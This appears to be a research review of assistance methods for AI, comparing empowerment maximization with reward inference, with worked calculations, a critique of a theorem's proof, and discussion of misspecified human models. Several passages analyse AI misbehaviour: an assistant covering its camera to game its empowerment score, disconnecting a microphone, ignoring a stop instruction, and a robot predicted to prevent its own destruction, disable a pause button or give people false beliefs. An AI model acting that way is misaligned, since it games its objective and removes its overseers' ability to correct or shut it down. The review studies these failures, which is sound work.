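The step can fail when a person makes a single choice between two actions. One action has value 1 and the other 0, and the person's goal determines which. The two goals are equally likely. With β = 1, the person takes the better action 73% of the time. The action's entropy is 0.693 nats when the goal is unknown and 0.582 nats when it is known, so the action carries 0.111 nats of information about the goal. The chosen action is worth 0.73 on average and a random one 0.5, an advantage of 0.23.

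| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Information the action gives about the goal | 0.111 |
| Limit from Lemma B.2 | 0.135 |
| Printed limit using the chosen action's value | 0.072 |
| Printed limit using its advantage over a random action | 0.007 |

The actual information exceeds both printed limits. The example uses two all-or-nothing goals instead of the paper's evenly spread rewards, but the limits also fail with the paper's distribution. If a person with β = 1 chooses one of ten states and stays there permanently, the choice carries about 0.0045 nats of information about their reward, while the weaker printed limit is about 0.0016 nats. A permanent choice violates the ergodicity assumption, but the proof of Lemma B.3 does not use it.

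The proof also gives the wrong number of possible sequences of K actions chosen from |A| options. It uses K × |A|, but the correct number is |A| to the power of K. With 5 actions and 10 steps, there are nearly 10 million sequences rather than 50, so the printed expression understates the maximum entropy of the sequences.

For a single decision, a valid link between information and reward does exist. The entropy shortfall of a Boltzmann-rational choice is exactly

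β × (expected value of the chosen action) − ln(average of exp(β × value) over all actions)

The logarithm in the second term is never smaller than β times the average value of a random action. This gives

information about the goal ≤ β × (expected advantage over a random action)

In the two-action example, the limit is 0.23 nats, above the true value of 0.111. An action that reveals a lot about the person's goal must therefore bring them more reward than acting at random would. This limit rises in proportion to that advantage, not to its square, and it applies to only one decision at a time, so it does not by itself fix the proof of the theorem.

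### Why a long horizon makes the person more random

The theorem keeps β fixed while γ approaches 1, which lengthens the horizon. Because the total reward stays between 0 and 1, a longer horizon divides it among more steps. Each action affects a smaller share of the total, so the difference in value between a good action and a bad one shrinks. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses based on these differences, so their choices become more and more random.

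Consider two rooms and two buttons, where each press determines which room the person is in at the next step. The third column below gives the chance of a sensible press for a person with β = 1 whose entire reward comes from one room. The last two columns give approximate values of the two sides of the theorem, averaged over all the reward functions the paper allows:

| γ | Difference in value between the buttons | Chance of pressing the better button | √𝓔 | (β / e) × J |
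|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 56% | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 52% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 50.2% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 50.02% | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The inequality fails in the first two rows and begins to hold at a γ of about 0.93. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only when γ is large enough. In the last two rows, however, the inequality holds because effective empowerment approaches zero while the person's reward approaches the 0.5 they would earn by pressing buttons at random.

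The same thing happens in any finite world where the effect of each action fades, if the assistant's policy stays fixed. The information per action shrinks roughly as (1 − γ)², while the number of steps that count grows only as 1/(1 − γ), so 𝓔 falls towards zero. Average reward falls only to 1/|S|, the average score of a state. The inequality therefore holds for a long enough horizon, though for a different reason from the one in the published proof.

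In this limit, the theorem gives little information about whether an assistant is useful. A second assistant could disconnect the buttons and move the person between the two rooms at random. The person would have no effective empowerment and would earn 0.5, compared with about 0.501 with working buttons and γ = 0.99. Both assistants satisfy the inequality, with almost the same right-hand side.

The result also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Adding the same amount to every state's reward changes J but not anyone's choices. The paper's text describes the rewards as averaging zero. If they did, random behaviour would earn nothing on average, and J would measure only what the person gains by acting on their preferences. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side would then be about 0.0003 and the left-hand side would still be 0.07, so the inequality would fail.

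A larger β could keep the person's behaviour purposeful. To press the better button 73% of the time, the person would need a β of about 11 at γ = 0.9 and about 101 at γ = 0.99. But the lower bound on their reward is inversely proportional to β, and at β = 101 it is only about 0.027 times √𝓔.

### Later versions and uses of the theorem

The latest listed revision of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, from January 2025, contains the same theorem and the same uncorrected step from Lemma B.2 to Lemma B.3 as the version in the NeurIPS proceedings. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, describes empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment is a proxy for the person's reward, though how good a proxy it is does not depend on this theorem alone.

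Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, test a hypothesis inspired by the theorem, that a language model agent with more effective empowerment should earn more reward on average across diverse goals. They report a strong correlation between the two in text-based games and in realistic web and tool-use tasks. When they added boxes to a grid world or disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, effective empowerment fell relative to its theoretical maximum, and average reward fell too.

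The two games nearly meet the theorem's assumption about goals. In the grid world, Song and colleagues drew each goal at random from the free squares, and in the puzzle they drew it from the 81 possible arrangements of four disks. But their evidence is a correlation between an agent's own empowerment and its own success. A capable agent may score well on both without either causing the other, so the correlation does not show that an assistant can increase a person's reward by maximizing that person's empowerment.

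Myers and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread rewards are a special case. They say their argument also works for some other distributions, but that in general it needs a correction term to favour the states that people are more likely to want. They do not derive this term. In the earlier example, it would have to favour the two likely goals over the eight unlikely ones. To calculate it, a designer would need to know how probable the different goals are, which effective empowerment does not otherwise require.

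## What goes wrong when reward inference misreads the person?

An assistant that infers reward interprets every action through its human model, so an error in the model can become an error about what the person wants. There are four kinds of error, which have different effects:

- **Wrong degree of rationality.** The person makes more or fewer mistakes than the assistant assumes.
- **Wrong kind of irrationality.** The person's mistakes follow a pattern, but the assistant treats them as random.
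- **Missing goal.** The person wants something that the assistant never considers.
- **Wrong options.** The assistant is mistaken about what the person could have done instead.

Where no source is named, the worked numbers below are original calculations.

### The wrong degree of rationality

Suppose a person is equally likely to want X or Y and has β = 1, but the assistant assumes β = 3. It sees one action that suits X. Someone with β = 3 would choose the right action 95% of the time, so the assistant's belief in X rises to 0.95. With the correct β, it would rise only to 0.73. Under the payoffs used earlier, delivering a goal is worthwhile only if the belief in it is above 0.8. The assistant therefore delivers X too early and earns 0.73 on average, although clearing the way to both goals would have earned 0.8. If the person acts at random, the assistant is just as confident but earns 0.5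 on average.

The table compares this assistant with one that assumes β = 1 and so clears the way after a single action:

| Person's true β | Assistant assumes β = 3 and delivers | Assistant assumes β = 1 and clears the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Assuming β = 3 does no harm here if the true β is above about 1.4, because delivering is then the right decision anyway. If β is really 3, the cautious assistant loses 0.15 by assuming the person makes more mistakes than they do.

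More evidence reduces this kind of error if the assistant waits for it. When β is 1, the majority of three actions points to the right goal 82% of the time, and the majority of nine does 93% of the time. The wrong β makes the assistant overconfident but doesn't change which goal it favours.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an algorithm with unlimited data on a person's behaviour infers a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. They prove that if the person is Boltzmann-rational, assuming the wrong β never changes the ranking. Someone with β = 1 behaves like someone with β = 3 whose rewards are all a third as large, and shrinking every reward by the same factor leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Because the result assumes unlimited data, it doesn't apply to an assistant that acts after one observation.

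### Mistakes that follow a pattern

More data can make reward inference worse when people's mistakes are not random. Suppose the control that suits X is closer than the one that suits Y. People who want X use the closer control 90% of the time, but people who want Y also use it 60% of the time.

An assistant that assumes random mistakes and β = 1 counts two more actions for X than for Y, so it gives X a probability of 88%. An assistant that accounts for the controls multiplies the odds of X by only 1.5 for each use of the near control and divides them by 4 for each use of the far control, so from the same ten actions it gives Y a probability of 96%. After 50 actions in the same proportions, the first assistant gives X, the wrong goal, a probability of more than 99.99%.

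Skalse and Abate show that, with unlimited data, the Boltzmann model leads to the right optimal policies despite such errors if and only if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often in every state. The person with the awkward controls doesn't meet this condition, because they use the control for X more often even when they want Y. A model that assumes flawless behaviour isn't robust to any misspecification.

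In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared algorithms that correctly modeled a person's irrationality with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. In one gridworld, a person who plans no more than four steps ahead heads for a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away to figure in their plans. The Boltzmann algorithm infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. Across random decision problems and a car environment, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some kinds of irrationality even made inference easier when the algorithm modeled them correctly.

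### Why behaviour can't reveal the pattern by itself

An assistant cannot learn both a person's goal and their pattern of mistakes from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all their biases, a "planner". For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the algorithm knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so further observation doesn't help.

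Three explanations predict the same steps when someone walks through door C: the person wants to go through it and plans well, wants to avoid it but reliably chooses the worst action, or wants nothing and walks there by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't work for inferring a person's reward. A program that describes the person as a perfect maximizer of whatever they do is about as short as any explanation can be, while a sensible account of their wishes and biases is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in an explanation adds almost nothing to its length. These arguments are only partly formal, because they depend on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, and what counts as reasonable is an open question.

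The same difficulty appears with X and Y. Suppose the assistant considers β = 3 and β = −3 equally likely, where a negative β means the person favours worse actions. Someone with β = 3 who wants X behaves exactly like someone with β = −3 who wants Y. The assistant's belief that the person wants X therefore stays at 0.5 however many actions it sees.

Designers have to rule out such cases with assumptions that don't come from the data, for example that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and note that people must share some of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Reward inference remains possible with such assumptions, but accurate predictions can't confirm them, because a model of a person may predict every action correctly and still have the person's preferences backwards.

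### Do small errors stay small?

No human model is perfect, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result. It measures model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choices and those the model predicts, and reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

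The discouraging result applies to any problem with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet the error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible error. This person departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

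The encouraging result is a bound:

average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average model error

Halving the model error halves the bound. The result requires that a single reward function fits the data best and that a property called strong log-concavity holds. The constant c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, the property means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this property, but many natural biases appeared to satisfy it.

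The researchers simulated people who underestimated randomness, gave too little weight to later rewards, misjudged the controls or were still learning the task. In each case, a small error in the model of the person came with a small error in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, many of whom misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players, then moved the assumed model of the player step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation. As the model improved, so did the estimate of where the player wanted to land. This was a favourable test, because the landing site was the only unknown and the true one was always among the candidates.

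Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to both the conditions and the measure of error. Several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and the distance between two rewards can be a poor guide to whether they lead to the same choice. For example, rewards of 1 and 100 for opening a door lead to the same choice, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 lead to opposite choices despite being much closer together.

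Skalse and Abate use a different distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when the two functions rank all policies identically. By this measure, the Boltzmann model and many others cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount. The same is true if the assistant is slightly wrong about what actions do. In their earlier paper, they had expected nearly correct assumptions to give similar policies, but left the question open.

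A small difference in discounting can mislead an assistant. Suppose entering a room gives a reward of 990 and the next step brings a penalty of 1,000. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 counts the later penalty as 990 when they enter, so it cancels the reward. Someone with a discount factor of 0.98 counts it as 980, so entering is worth 10 to them, which outweighs ordinary rewards of 1. An assistant that assumes 0.99 for this second person will conclude that they like the room for its own sake.

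Few everyday tasks involve large rewards and penalties that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one remains in the set. For example, a wrong discount factor may be harmless if only one transition carries reward. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't show that large errors are common, so they are compatible with the results from Lunar Lander.

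### A goal that isn't on the list

Bayes' rule divides all of the assistant's belief among the goals it considers. If evidence counts against one goal, belief shifts to the others, even when none of them explains the person's behaviour well.

Suppose the person wants Z, but the assistant considers only X and Y. Z lies in roughly the same direction as X, so seven of the person's ten actions suit X and three suit Y. If the assistant assumes β = 1, it ends up assigning X a probability of 0.98. If it assumes β = 3, the probability exceeds 0.9999, although someone with β = 3 who wanted X would rarely make three mistakes in ten actions. In both cases, the assistant delivers X and receives no reward.

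Hedging doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant hedges only between the goals on its list. If the list contains X and Y but the person wants Z, clearing the way to X and Y helps only if it happens to clear the way to Z. Even an exact solution to the assistance game can then do worse than maximizing empowerment, because it relies on the wrong goal distribution.

### Options the person never had

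A choice reveals a preference only in comparison with the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

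If the shopper saw only one pack, the purchase is no evidence of which of the two they would prefer. A robot that starts with a 0.5 probability that they prefer the flashy one should stay at 0.5. If it assumes that the shopper compared the packs with β = 1, that probability rises to 0.73 after one purchase and 0.95 after three, so repetition makes the error worse, as it did with the awkward controls.

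Freedman and colleagues tested random combinations of the options a person actually had and the options the robot assumed they had in four gridworlds. The median loss of reward was zero, so a wrong set of options often made no difference to what the robot did. The robot tended to be overconfident when its set omitted some of the person's options but included the best one, and underconfident when its set contained extra options. They also proved that the gains and losses from these two errors cancel on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the actual one while the robot assumes the other.

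The largest losses came when the person didn't have the best option, and the options they had and the options the robot assumed they had each included some that the other lacked. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the robot's assumed options under their true reward. The robot assumes they preferred it to the others, so it infers roughly the opposite of what they want.

In one experiment with a more realistic mistake, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Its resulting beliefs were badly wrong and lowered the reward by 0.67, in a task where the goal was worth 2. An assistant can also cause this kind of error by blocking a path. If it doesn't account for the blockage, it may mistake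 the person's detour for a preference.

### When the person says stop

An instruction to stop is another action that the assistant has to interpret. The off-switch game is a small model of this. A robot is considering an action that is worth 1 to the person if good and −1 if bad. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

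Let b be the robot's belief that the action is good and q the probability that the person makes the right decision. The expected rewards are

act immediately: 2b − 1

let the person decide: b + q − 1

Waiting for the person to decide is better than acting when q is greater than b, that is, when the person is more likely to be right than the robot. If b is 0.7 and the person never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 0.7 and acting only 0.4. If the person is right 60% of the time, waiting is worth 0.3, so the robot does better to act. The robot accepts correction only because it is uncertain and trusts the person's judgement.

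Overconfidence removes the robot's reason to wait for the person. Suppose a wrong β has raised b to 0.95 when it should be 0.73, and the person decides correctly 90% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 0.90 and waiting 0.85, so it acts. With the correct belief, it would have waited, because acting is worth only 0.46 and waiting 0.63.

A missing goal can make the robot ignore the person entirely. Suppose the robot in the hallway example considers only reward functions that reward arrival, and the person it is carrying tells it to stop. Every reward function it considers favours continuing, so b is 1. The robot can explain the instruction only as a mistake, and repeating the instruction doesn't change its belief.

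A robot that always obeys avoids this failure, but it also carries out the person's mistakes. If each instruction names the right goal 73% of the time, a robot that obeys a single instruction succeeds at that rate. A robot that infers the goal from three instructions can follow the majority and succeed 82% of the time. But if the person wants Z and the inferring robot considers only X and Y, it always fails, while the obedient robot still succeeds 73% of the time. Which robot is better depends on whether the person's mistakes or the robot's modelling errors are worse.

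Correction can fail even when the robot's list of possible goals includes the true one. In the block-building task from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the person could correct the robot only if it initially gave the wrong goal a probability of at most two thirds. The wrong goal allowed two equally good moves in that task. If it had allowed four, the limit would have been four fifths.

### Better models, wider beliefs and questions

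Hong and colleagues conclude that richer human models are worth building, because better models gave better reward estimates in all their experiments. The main difficulty is getting the extra detail. They cite earlier work in which researchers struggled to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks without prior knowledge, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

The assistant could also consider more than one value of β, for example by treating β = 0 and β = 3 as equally likely instead of assuming 3. One action that suits X then raises its belief in X to 0.73 instead of 0.95, so the assistant clears the way. A second consistent action raises the belief to 0.82, because consistent behaviour is also evidence that the person isn't acting at random. The assistant can then deliver.

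A wider range of goals helps in a similar way, but an assistant that expects many mistakes is less likely to detect that its model of the person is wrong. Suppose the assistant initially assigns 10% probability to "none of these" and treats a person with an unlisted goal as equally likely to take either action. It then sees seven actions that suit X and three that suit Y. If it assumes β = 3, the probability of "none of these" rises to 74%, because someone who wanted X would rarely make so many mistakes. If it assumes β = 1, the probability falls slightly to 9%, because it expects about three mistakes in ten.

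Some errors are easier to detect. Freedman and colleagues point out that if the person does something the robot had ruled out, the robot's set of options must be wrong, and they recommend switching to a safe fallback policy. The shopper gives no such warning, because the robot's list included buying the flashy pack. When the list also includes an option the person didn't notice, the robot draws wrong conclusions even though the person does nothing it had ruled out.

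Asking can correct a wrong β, because a truthful answer identifies the goal however clumsy the person's actions are. If each question reduces the reward by 0.1, asking and then delivering yields 0.9, compared with 0.8 for clearing the way. The advantage disappears if the answer is right less than 90% of the time. Asking also fails when the question's options leave out the person's goal, since someone who wants Z can't correctly answer "X or Y?".

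### Approval as evidence

Chatbot developers often rely on ratings, a simpler kind of answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined what such ratings show about whether an assistant serves its users. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

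The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. This differs from low empowerment in the information-theoretic sense, because a person can have many options and still be disempowered, for instance if they choose based on a delusion.

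Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. People often asked for verdicts on their partners or complete scripts for personal messages, and then accepted what they got.

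To study approval, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three types. The pattern changed when the text contained signs of actual harm:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs up compared with average |
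|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements that weren't their own | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | Much lower |

Evidence of distorted actions often included regret. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that the assistant had drafted, then wrote that the words weren't really theirs. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, so they had no reason to complain. An assistant that treats a thumbs up as evidence of benefit therefore makes systematic errors, because the rating depends on what the person believes at that moment, and the assistant may have distorted those beliefs.

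The comparison has several weaknesses. Users chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The ratings in the last two rows are low partly because the classifier picked out conversations in which users expressed regret. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings could reflect a genuine wish to defer to the assistant.

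They also tested whether training on preferences would encourage disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies, then used a preference model to select the best. A preference model is trained to predict which replies people prefer, and this one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model neither amplified nor corrected the tendency in the raw ratings.

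## When does maximizing control fail the person it is meant to help?

An assistant that maximizes control can get in the way of someone whose goal would leave them with fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives an example against its own method: a family that has a child has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, yet an assistant should not try to prevent the child. If the number of possible destinations falls from 16 to 4, the family's empowerment over its holidays drops from 4 bits to 2. The formula has no entry for the fact that they wanted the child. (Worked numbers without a named source are again original calculations.)

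A child also makes new experiences possible, so whether parenthood lowers total empowerment depends on what the state description includes. But the assistant would still be deciding by counting outcomes, without considering what the parents want.

### Goals that close options

People often benefit from finishing something, settling down or resting. Empowerment measures only what they could still change. Suppose someone wants a permanent home and eight flats are available. An assistant can arrange a permanent lease on the flat they pick, or a series of short lets, so that they pick again from all eight every month. Each choice among eight flats gives 3 bits of empowerment. Once they have signed a lease, the person gets a reward of 1 in every later month. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are:

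| Arrangement | Empowerment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent lease | 3 bits | 9 |
| Short lets | 30 bits | 0 |

The lease is scored only for the one choice it offers, not for the years in the chosen home, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment arranges the short lets. Du and colleagues saw a similar effect in Lunar Lander, where a copilot that weighted empowerment too heavily hovered instead of landing.

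Rest has no value under either definition of empowerment. While someone sleeps, their actions don't vary, so their effective empowerment is zero, and an assistant could raise the total by keeping them awake. Under the capacity definition, a sleeper still counts as able to act, so sleep doesn't change their empowerment.

People also let the world change them, for example when they take advice or learn a craft. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), Sensorimotor AI's summary of a talk, reports that Abel proved no agent can maximize both its empowerment and its plasticity, which is roughly how much its observations influence its actions. The result is about maximizing both, so a modest gain in control need not make a person less open to influence.

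Options that nobody wants cause the opposite problem. They still raise capacity, as the seven switches described earlier did, so the assistant always has a reason to add more.

A longer horizon fixes some of these failures. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes an example from the grid-world experiments of Franzmeyer and colleagues. With a short horizon, the assistant blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel that offered few options but led to a large reward. It got out of the way when given a longer horizon. A longer horizon doesn't help with the lease, because the person's choice of flat stays closed however far ahead the assistant looks.

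### What empowerment assumes about people

Empowerment needs no model of what a person wants, but it assumes that they can find and use every option, because capacity is a maximum over all possible ways of acting. Cannell points out that anyone with a keyboard could, in principle, type a fairly short string of characters that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Measured by capacity, that money is as accessible as the money in their own bank account, even though the option is worthless because nobody can work out the right string.

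Heitzig and Potham make the assumption explicit by comparing capacity with their own measure of power for a person who makes a single choice. If each outcome is one possible goal, ζ = 1 and the person is fully rational, Heitzig and Potham's measure is never lower than capacity. This is not guaranteed when the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower Heitzig and Potham's measure but don't change capacity.

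Effective empowerment has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the person's present habits. Suppose a door to seven rooms has been locked for years and the person has stopped trying it. Unlocking it raises capacity from 0 to 3 bits, since the person could then be in any of eight places. But effective empowerment stays at 0, and the assistant gets no credit, unless the person learns that the door is open and starts to use it. An assistant that learns by trial and error might discover that it helps to tell the person the door is open, but only if it happens to do so during training and the person responds.

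Both measures also depend on a correct list of the person's actions. Suppose a passenger in a lift presses the wrong button in one trip out of ten and corrects it by voice, so the lift goes to the floor they named. The assistant records button presses but not speech, so the corrections look like random faults, and the measured information between button and floor is about 0.53 bits. If the assistant disconnects the microphone, the measure rises to 1 bit, but the passenger can no longer correct mistakes. The assistant can therefore have a reason to block an action that is missing from its list, because the effects of that action look like noise.

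### How the score can rise without any benefit

Myers and colleagues assume in their method, ESR, that the person and the assistant see the same state. They warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might resort to reward hacking, earning a high score without doing what the designer intended.

For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, always from morning to night, and the person carries an umbrella exactly when it rains. If the assistant sees the rain, it learns nothing new from the umbrella about whether the street will be wet that evening, so the person's action provides 0 bits of information. If the assistant covers its camera until the person has left, it can infer from the umbrella whether the street will be wet, and the information rises to 1 bit, even though the person has no more influence over the weather than before.

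An assistant can also exploit how the outcome is defined. Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's influence on what it perceives. Cannell notes that under such a definition a mirror gives high empowerment, as does a computer command that repeats whatever the user types. Measuring influence on the state of the world largely avoids this problem, but a person can still have influence that is useless to them. In the comments on Cannell's essay, a critic imagined an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but couldn't use it to get anything they want.

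The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with a keyboard. With 26 letter keys, each keystroke can carry up to 4.7 bits. If an assistant rearranges the letters in a fixed but unfamiliar order, capacity is still 4.7 bits, because each key produces a different letter. Effective empowerment doesn't change either if the person goes on typing as before. But they can't write a sentence until they learn the new layout.

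An assistant can also raise effective empowerment by changing the person's habits. If it persuades someone who takes the same walk every day to choose at random among four equally good walks, the score rises from 0 to 2 bits a day. The increase is the same whether or not they enjoy the variety.

### Weighting likely goals or adding a small bonus

One fix is to use the belief-weighted score described earlier. Suppose the assistant gives probability b to the goal of having a child and divides the rest equally among the 16 holiday destinations. If the couple have the child, they can still reach 4 of the 16, so the score is b + (1 − b)/4. If they don't, they can reach all 16, so the score is 1 − b. The assistant therefore helps the couple have the child if b is above about 0.43 and hinders them if b is lower.

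This repair brings inference back. The designer has to supply b or let the assistant learn it from the couple's behaviour, and both options require a list of goals. If the list omits having a child, the assistant behaves as it did before the repair.

Another fix is to add empowerment as a small bonus to a task reward, as Du and colleagues did. Suppose the assistant's objective includes a reward of 1 for each month in a permanent home, plus c for each bit of empowerment. The lease is worth 9 + 3c and the short lets 30c, so the assistant arranges the lease only if c is below ⅓. If the reward for a home were 0.1 a month, c would have to be below about 0.03. The designer must therefore know what the task is and roughly how much it matters to the person before setting the bonus.

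### Measuring power by the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham replace capacity with the ability to attain possible goals. Their robot needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal, and it combines people's abilities in stages:

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C(g) | 1 if g is already attained; otherwise γ × the expected C(g) at the next step | Discounted probability that a person attains goal g |
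| I | log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over goals | One person's power |
| P | −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people | Power of everyone at one moment |
| L | −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ], summed over future steps t | Power over the long run |

C(g) is 0 if the story ends without the goal being reached. The first formula uses the person's discount factor, and the last uses the robot's. As before, ζ gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Higher values of ξ, η and ρ put more weight on avoiding inequality between people, unevenness over time and uncertainty.

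Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from requirements. The possible goals must cover every state, and adding a goal the person cannot reach must not change their power. If two parts of someone's life don't affect each other, their total power must be the sum of their power in each part. The formula for P must treat people alike and favour transfers of power from the more powerful to the less powerful. The discounted probability in C is a pragmatic choice, because the requirements allow other forms.

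The last formula affects how the robot treats groups. Myers and colleagues designed their method for one person and warned that practitioners must be careful about whose empowerment they maximize, since an assistant could serve one person at a bystander's expense. They add that someone could reverse the objective's sign to handicap political opponents. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, P, protects the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, P is −0.09, and no further gain for the first person can raise it above 0. With ξ = 3, if eight people have 1 bit each and one loses theirs, no gain for the other seven can make up for the loss.

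#### Predicted behaviour

The robot chooses actions with higher L more often, but doesn't always choose the highest, because the measure may miss some aspects of power. Besides limiting the number of options it offers, it sometimes asks for confirmation. Suppose a person wants A or B, makes a mistake in 10% of their replies, and discounts each step by 0.99. If a reply fails to confirm the order, they start again. The formula gives these results:

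| Matching replies the robot requires | Discounted chance of the right outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks the person to confirm once before it acts. A robot that maximizes capacity has no such reason to ask, since capacity doesn't account for mistakes. Heitzig and Potham also prove that their robot would commit to a course of action in advance if it could, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. They expect it to follow social norms for a similar reason, but don't prove this.

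One less welcome prediction is that the robot would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. In the paper's numerical example, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the robot keeps the pause button working if the chance that the person will pause it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

That figure appears to rest on an error. The calculation uses y^α for a person with y bits of power, but the definition of L requires 2^(αy). Using 2^(αy) and setting ξ, η and ρ to 1 gives a limit of about 1 in 1,000. The robot would then disable the pause button in many cases where the paper predicts it would leave the button alone.

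Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, or might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. To discourage dependence, they suggest making the robot assume it might break down or turn against people's interests. Another proposal uses the measure as a limit, so that the robot infers and serves one person's goals but may not take actions that reduce everyone's long-run power. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave tests in large environments to later work.

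#### What the new measure leaves unsolved

The measure of control depends on how the designer divides up the goals. If the list contains eight kinds of coffee and one kind of tea, a machine that makes all the coffees gives a person 3 bits, and a kettle that makes only the tea gives them 0. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state as a goal, which avoids a separate list but makes the result depend on how finely the world model distinguishes states.

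Goals that close options remain difficult too. With a child as a seventeenth goal alongside the 16 holiday destinations, and ignoring delays, a robot that leaves a couple free to have a child gives each of them log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, before they decide, compared with 4 bits if it would prevent it. Once they have the child, only 4 destinations are still reachable, so each of them has 5 goals, or 2.32 bits. Leaving them free therefore gains 0.09 bits per person before the decision, but 1.77 bits are lost if they have the child. Whether the robot leaves them free depends on how much weight it gives the future and the probability it assigns to their having a child.

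Each new person also lowers the aggregate P, because they add a positive term to the sum. With ξ = 1, two parents with 3 bits each give P = 2. Adding a child with 1 bit lowers P to 0.42, even if the parents lose nothing. Heitzig and Potham's model takes the set of people as fixed, so it isn't designed to judge births, and they expect problems of population ethics to arise when the method is applied on a very large scale.

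### Does long-run control cover most of what people value?

Cannell argues that these conflicts matter less over long periods. Whatever people want in the distant future, they will probably need health, knowledge, wealth and influence to get it. An AI could therefore serve them without a detailed model of their values. He adds that an AI seeking power for itself would need a way to estimate its own empowerment, so designers could use the same method to estimate people's empowerment instead.

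He formally claims, without proof, that as the discount factor approaches 1, the best plan for gaining power converges with the best plan for achieving a person's own goals, for a wide class of goals. Even if the two plans agree at nearly every step, they can lead to very different rewards.

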